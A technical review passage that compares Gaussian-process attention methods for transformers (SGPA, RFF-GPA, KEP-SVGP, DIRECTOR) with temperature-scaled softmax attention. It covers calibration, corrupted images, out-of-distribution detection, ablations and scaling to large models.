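SGPA has the lowest ECE but also the lowest accuracy and the highest NLL. If each network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. Average confidence is then 0.780 for softmax attention, 0.690 for SGPA and 0.805 for RFF-GPA. SGPA has a lower ECE than softmax attention because its confidence is 9 points lower while its accuracy is only 5 points lower. RFF-GPA is slightly more confident than softmax attention, but its ECE is lower because its accuracy is higher by a larger margin.

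SGPA's loss of accuracy may come from the training recipe. Chen and Li trained a kernel-attention network for 100 epochs, then started SGPA from it and trained for 500 more. Mahfoozi and colleagues describe one recipe for all methods and don't mention starting from a pretrained network. They also used 16 inducing points per head instead of 32, but Chen and Li found that this change made little difference.

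Temperature scaling removed most of a network's ECE in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but in Mahfoozi and colleagues' experiments it cut the ECE on CIFAR-10 only from 0.065 to 0.062. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts to sort into 20 topics, it lowered the NLL from 1.483 to 1.224 but the ECE only from 0.158 to 0.152. Mahfoozi and colleagues don't explain why the ECE fell so little. If they fitted the temperature poorly, their comparison understates what temperature scaling can do.

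The table compares temperature-scaled softmax attention with RFF-GPA on all six datasets and gives the standard deviation over runs. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains pictures of house numbers. The task in Hyperpartisan is to decide whether a news article is extremely one-sided.

| Dataset | ECE, scaled softmax | ECE, RFF-GPA | NLL, scaled softmax | NLL, RFF-GPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
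| Fashion-MNIST | 0.031 ± 0.003 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.304 ± 0.008 | 0.252 ± 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 ± 0.001 | 0.046 ± 0.003 | 0.814 ± 0.024 | 0.713 ± 0.007 |
| SVHN | 0.027 ± 0.001 | 0.013 ± 0.001 | 0.305 ± 0.019 | 0.292 ± 0.001 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.152 ± 0.006 | 0.130 ± 0.010 | 1.224 ± 0.041 | 1.316 ± 0.050 |
| Hyperpartisan | 0.114 ± 0.001 | 0.123 ± 0.017 | 0.527 ± 0.030 | 0.501 ± 0.007 |
| SST-2 | 0.127 ± 0.009 | 0.105 ± 0.011 | 0.555 ± 0.017 | 0.546 ± 0.062 |

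RFF-GPA has the lower ECE on five of the six datasets. On NLL, RFF-GPA leads clearly on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, scaled softmax attention leads on 20 Newsgroups, and the other three differences are within the variation between runs. RFF-CGP has the best average ECE on Hyperpartisan (0.111), but its standard deviation is 0.028, so it can't be distinguished from scaled softmax attention (0.114). On 20 Newsgroups, RFF-CGP has an NLL of 1.643, worse than that of unscaled softmax attention.

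The comparison also applies temperature scaling only to softmax attention. Mahfoozi and colleagues point out that it could be combined with any of the methods, including theirs. Applying it to all of them would show whether GP attention produces probabilities that adjusting a single temperature cannot reproduce.

### KEP-SVGP and the diffusion-inspired method

Chen and colleagues designed KEP-SVGP to keep queries and keys separate, and they report better calibration without a loss of accuracy. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* tested it again alongside SGPA and softmax attention, with seven-layer networks for images and five-layer networks for text. It also introduced a new method, DIRECTOR, for networks that already exist. Its starting point is that fitting a separate GP in each layer ignores how the layers depend on each other. In KEP-SVGP,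 the correlation between the first layer's features and later ones drops quickly. DIRECTOR works in three steps:

1. Regroup the network's operations so that every block ends with attention. This changes no computation, but with GP attention each block now turns its input into a Gaussian distribution.
2. Train one small transformer block to imitate the Gaussian steps of all the layers. A second term in the loss rewards correct final predictions.
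3. Classify a new input by applying this block once per layer and drawing a random sample each time, much as a diffusion model builds an image in small random steps.

The table gives the ECE in percent and then the NLL, averaged over five runs. The KEP-SVGP results are for the version with GP attention in every layer. For DIRECTOR, the team used the configuration it considered best for each dataset, which favours DIRECTOR.

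| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12.5 / 1.091 | 30.7 / 3.271 | 7.0 / 0.395 | 26.4 / 1.966 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 9.2 / 0.658 | 17.1 / 2.157 | 2.9 / 0.341 | 23.2 / 1.104 |
| SGPA | 1.9 / 0.711 | 10.3 / 1.910 | 6.0 / 0.396 | 26.2 / 2.865 |
| KEP-SVGP | 7.0 / 0.589 | 21.3 / 2.241 | 7.8 / 0.517 | 19.0 / 1.183 |
| DIRECTOR | 5.2 / 0.484 | 21.4 / 2.055 | 3.2 / 0.324 | 12.9 / 0.768 |

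GP attention improved on temperature scaling most clearly with SGPA on CIFAR-100. SGPA was about as accurate as softmax attention (52.8% against 52.9%) and had lower ECE and NLL than temperature-scaled softmax attention. On CIFAR-10 it again had the lowest ECE, but it lost 8 points of accuracy and its NLL was worse than that of scaled softmax attention. On CoLA its NLL was worse than that of unscaled softmax attention.

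KEP-SVGP had a lower NLL than temperature-scaled softmax attention only on CIFAR-10. It was 1.2 points less accurate than softmax attention on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. With GP attention in only the last layer, its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 10.9%, so most of the improvement came from the earlier layers.

DIRECTOR had the lowest NLL on three of the four datasets and a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all four. On CIFAR-100, however, its ECE was higher than that of scaled softmax attention. Some of its results also varied a lot, such as its ECE of 12.9% on CoLA, which has a standard error of 5.7 points.

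It is unclear how much of DIRECTOR's improvement comes from uncertainty. The method trains on the labels a second time, and it replaces a network of 6.24 million parameters with one of 2.7 million that reuses the same block at every layer. Both changes could reduce overfitting. DIRECTOR also improved the softmax network, which never had GP attention, raising its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 83.8% to 85.7% and lowering its ECE from 12.5% to 9.7%. Temperature scaling lowered the same network's ECE slightly more.

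### Corrupted images

A distance-based variance should be most useful when the data change. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Mahfoozi and colleagues tested the networks they had trained on clean images. At the worst severity, the averages over all corruptions were:

| Attention | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
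|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.503 | 1.718 | 0.209 |
| SGPA | 0.441 | 1.770 | 0.161 |
| RFF-CGP | 0.490 | 1.714 | 0.197 |
| RFF-GPA | 0.514 | 1.613 | 0.160 |

RFF-GPA had the lowest ECE and NLL at every level of corruption, but its ECE still more than tripled from its value on the clean images. If we again estimate average confidence by adding ECE to accuracy, RFF-GPA's confidence fell by about 13 points between the clean images and the worst corruption, while its accuracy fell by 24.5. Softmax attention's confidence fell by about 7 points and its accuracy by 21. RFF-GPA's confidence therefore responded more to the corruption, but it fell only about half as much as its accuracy.

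This comparison leaves out temperature scaling. Chen and Li also left it out of their tests on shifted data, arguing that it is meant for familiar data. But a network that is overconfident on clean images is usually more overconfident on corrupted ones, so a temperature fitted on clean images would reduce its overconfidence on both. Temperature scaling takes very little compute, and without it the results show only that GP attention beats an uncorrected softmax network.

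Chen and Li's networks were much less reliable under the worst corruption. Without altered training images, the NLL was 5.26 for softmax attention and 2.38 for SGPA, and both are worse than the 2.30 obtained by giving every class equal probability. With altered training images, SGPA had the lower NLL (1.51 against 2.58), but softmax attention classified more images correctly (65.0% against 57.1%). Kernel attention with dropout had about the same NLL as SGPA (1.50).

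On the same corrupted images, Bui and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.192 for their correlated GP, compared with 0.292 for symmetric kernel attention without a variance and 0.487 for SGPA. The SGPA figure is hard to believe as an ordinary ECE. SGPA's error rate was 40%, and a network that is overconfident at every confidence level can't have an ECE above its error rate, because its confidence can't exceed 100%. Severe underconfidence could in principle produce such a figure, but the NLL of 2.63 suggests overconfidence.

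That NLL also differs from Chen and Li's own results, in which SGPA had an NLL of 1.59, averaged over the five severities, at almost the same accuracy. Bui and colleagues' version had about the same NLL as symmetric kernel attention without a variance (2.59), so they may not have reproduced the method fully. The correlated GP's NLL of 1.52 is only slightly better than Chen and Li's 1.59, and its sparse version's 1.79 is worse.

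On CoLA sentences from unfamiliar sources, the correlated GP had an NLL of 0.749 and SGPA had an NLL of 0.876, both worse than predicting 50% for every sentence. The sparse version of the correlated GP had an NLL of 2.243. Bui and colleagues didn't include softmax attention or temperature scaling in these comparisons.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

A network's uncertainty can also help identify images of a kind absent from its training data. The usual test mixes familiar and unfamiliar images, ranks them by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, and uses AUROC to measure how well the ranking separates the two groups.

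For networks trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, SGPA detected out-of-distribution images better than softmax attention, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.689 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.720 against 0.698 on house numbers. With data augmentation, softmax attention did better on CIFAR-100 images (0.825 against 0.801), and the two were practically equal on house numbers (0.874 against 0.875). On average, ensembles did better than any single network.

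*Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* reports a worse result for GP attention. On house numbers, the AUROC was 87.1% for softmax attention, 77.2% for KEP-SVGP in every layer and 61.6% for SGPA. Using KEP-SVGP in only the last two layers and then applying DIRECTOR gave the best result, 92.1%. Standard errors on this dataset reach 21 points for some methods, but SGPA also trailed softmax attention on pictures of indoor scenes, with 67.3% against 88.4%.

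A GP's variance grows with distance only in the space of learned vectors, and the earlier layers can map an unfamiliar image close to familiar ones, where the variance is low. Chen and Li acknowledge that it is less obvious how a kernel on learned vectors measures similarity. Bui and colleagues found little benefit from a variance. Averaged over four ways of scoring images, the AUROC was 70.1% for both asymmetric kernel attention and SGPA, and 71.0% for the sparse correlated GP.

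### Kernel, variance or averaging

GP attention changes three things at once. It replaces the softmax with a kernel, adds a variance, and averages predictions over random samples. Chen and Li's results on CIFAR-10 without altered images make it possible to separate them approximately. Going from softmax attention to SGPA lowered the NLL by 1.597 in total:

| Change | Drop in NLL | Share of the total |
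|---|---|---|
| Softmax to kernel attention | 0.955 | 60% |
| Adding Monte Carlo dropout | 0.561 | 35% |
| Replacing dropout with SGPA | 0.082 | 5% |

For the all-class ECE, the corresponding shares are 31%, 51% and 18%. The order of the steps affects the shares, and dropout's random passes differ from SGPA's. Still, SGPA adds little beyond kernel attention, which needs no GP, and Monte Carlo dropout, which is available for any network trained with dropout.

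Even the last 5% may not come from the variance. Chen and Li also tested a version of SGPA that kept the variance formula but used plain kernel attention as its mean, without the extra terms from the global keys. Its NLL was 0.788, slightly worse than the 0.779 of kernel attention with dropout. Adding the extra terms lowered the NLL to 0.697 and raised accuracy from 75.1% to 77.9%, which Chen and Li attribute to faster training. On this evidence, a better mean explains SGPA's advantage over dropout at least as well as its variance does.

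An ensemble of kernel-attention networks with no variance had about the same NLL and ECE as SGPA and was 4.5 points more accurate. Averaging several different predictions can therefore improve NLL and ECE about as much as SGPA does, but this requires training several networks.

Bui and colleagues' correlated GP draws no samples, so averaging over samples can't explain why it is better calibrated than ordinary kernel attention on corrupted images. The cause could be the penalty for improbable outputs in its training loss, or the different attention matrix that its two GPs produce. The experiments don't distinguish between them.

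Mahfoozi and colleagues report no tests that separate the effects of the kernel, the variance and the sampling in RFF-GPA. Its higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that the new kernel or the random features helped the network learn, apart from any effect on uncertainty. Setting the variance to zero in a trained network would help separate these effects, as would swapping variances between inputs with similar confidence, as Liang and colleagues did with routing entropies.

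### Large pretrained models

Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers with one to seven layers. The main experiments with DIRECTOR use networks of 3.4 and 6.2 million parameters. Although the method is for "pretrained" transformers, the team trained these networks on the same datasets it used for testing. Supplementary experiments include an 86-million-parameter vision transformer and a Qwen-2.5 language model with 494 million parameters, which is still much smaller than current AI assistants.

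No published study appears to have put GP attention into a large language model and compared its calibration with that of the original. One obstacle, according to Chen and Li, is that their method needs a valid kernel in place of the softmax, so nobody can fine-tune existing pretrained parameters with it. Pretraining a new model was too expensive for them, and they left text generation to future work.

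The extra computation would matter at that scale. On CIFAR-10, a training epoch took 139 seconds with SGPA and 31 seconds with ordinary training, and 10 test-time passes with SGPA took about four times as long as 10 with dropout. RFF-GPA needs less computation on long sequences, but Mahfoozi and colleagues tested its calibration only on classification of sequences of at most 512 tokens.

The small experiments may also overstate the benefit for large models. GP attention helped most where the softmax network had badly overfitted a small dataset, and its advantage shrank when Chen and Li reduced the overfitting by training on altered images. If a pretrained language model is already roughly calibrated, a new attention layer has less miscalibration to correct. Miscalibration that appears after reinforcement learning is a different problem, and none of these studies tested GP attention on it.
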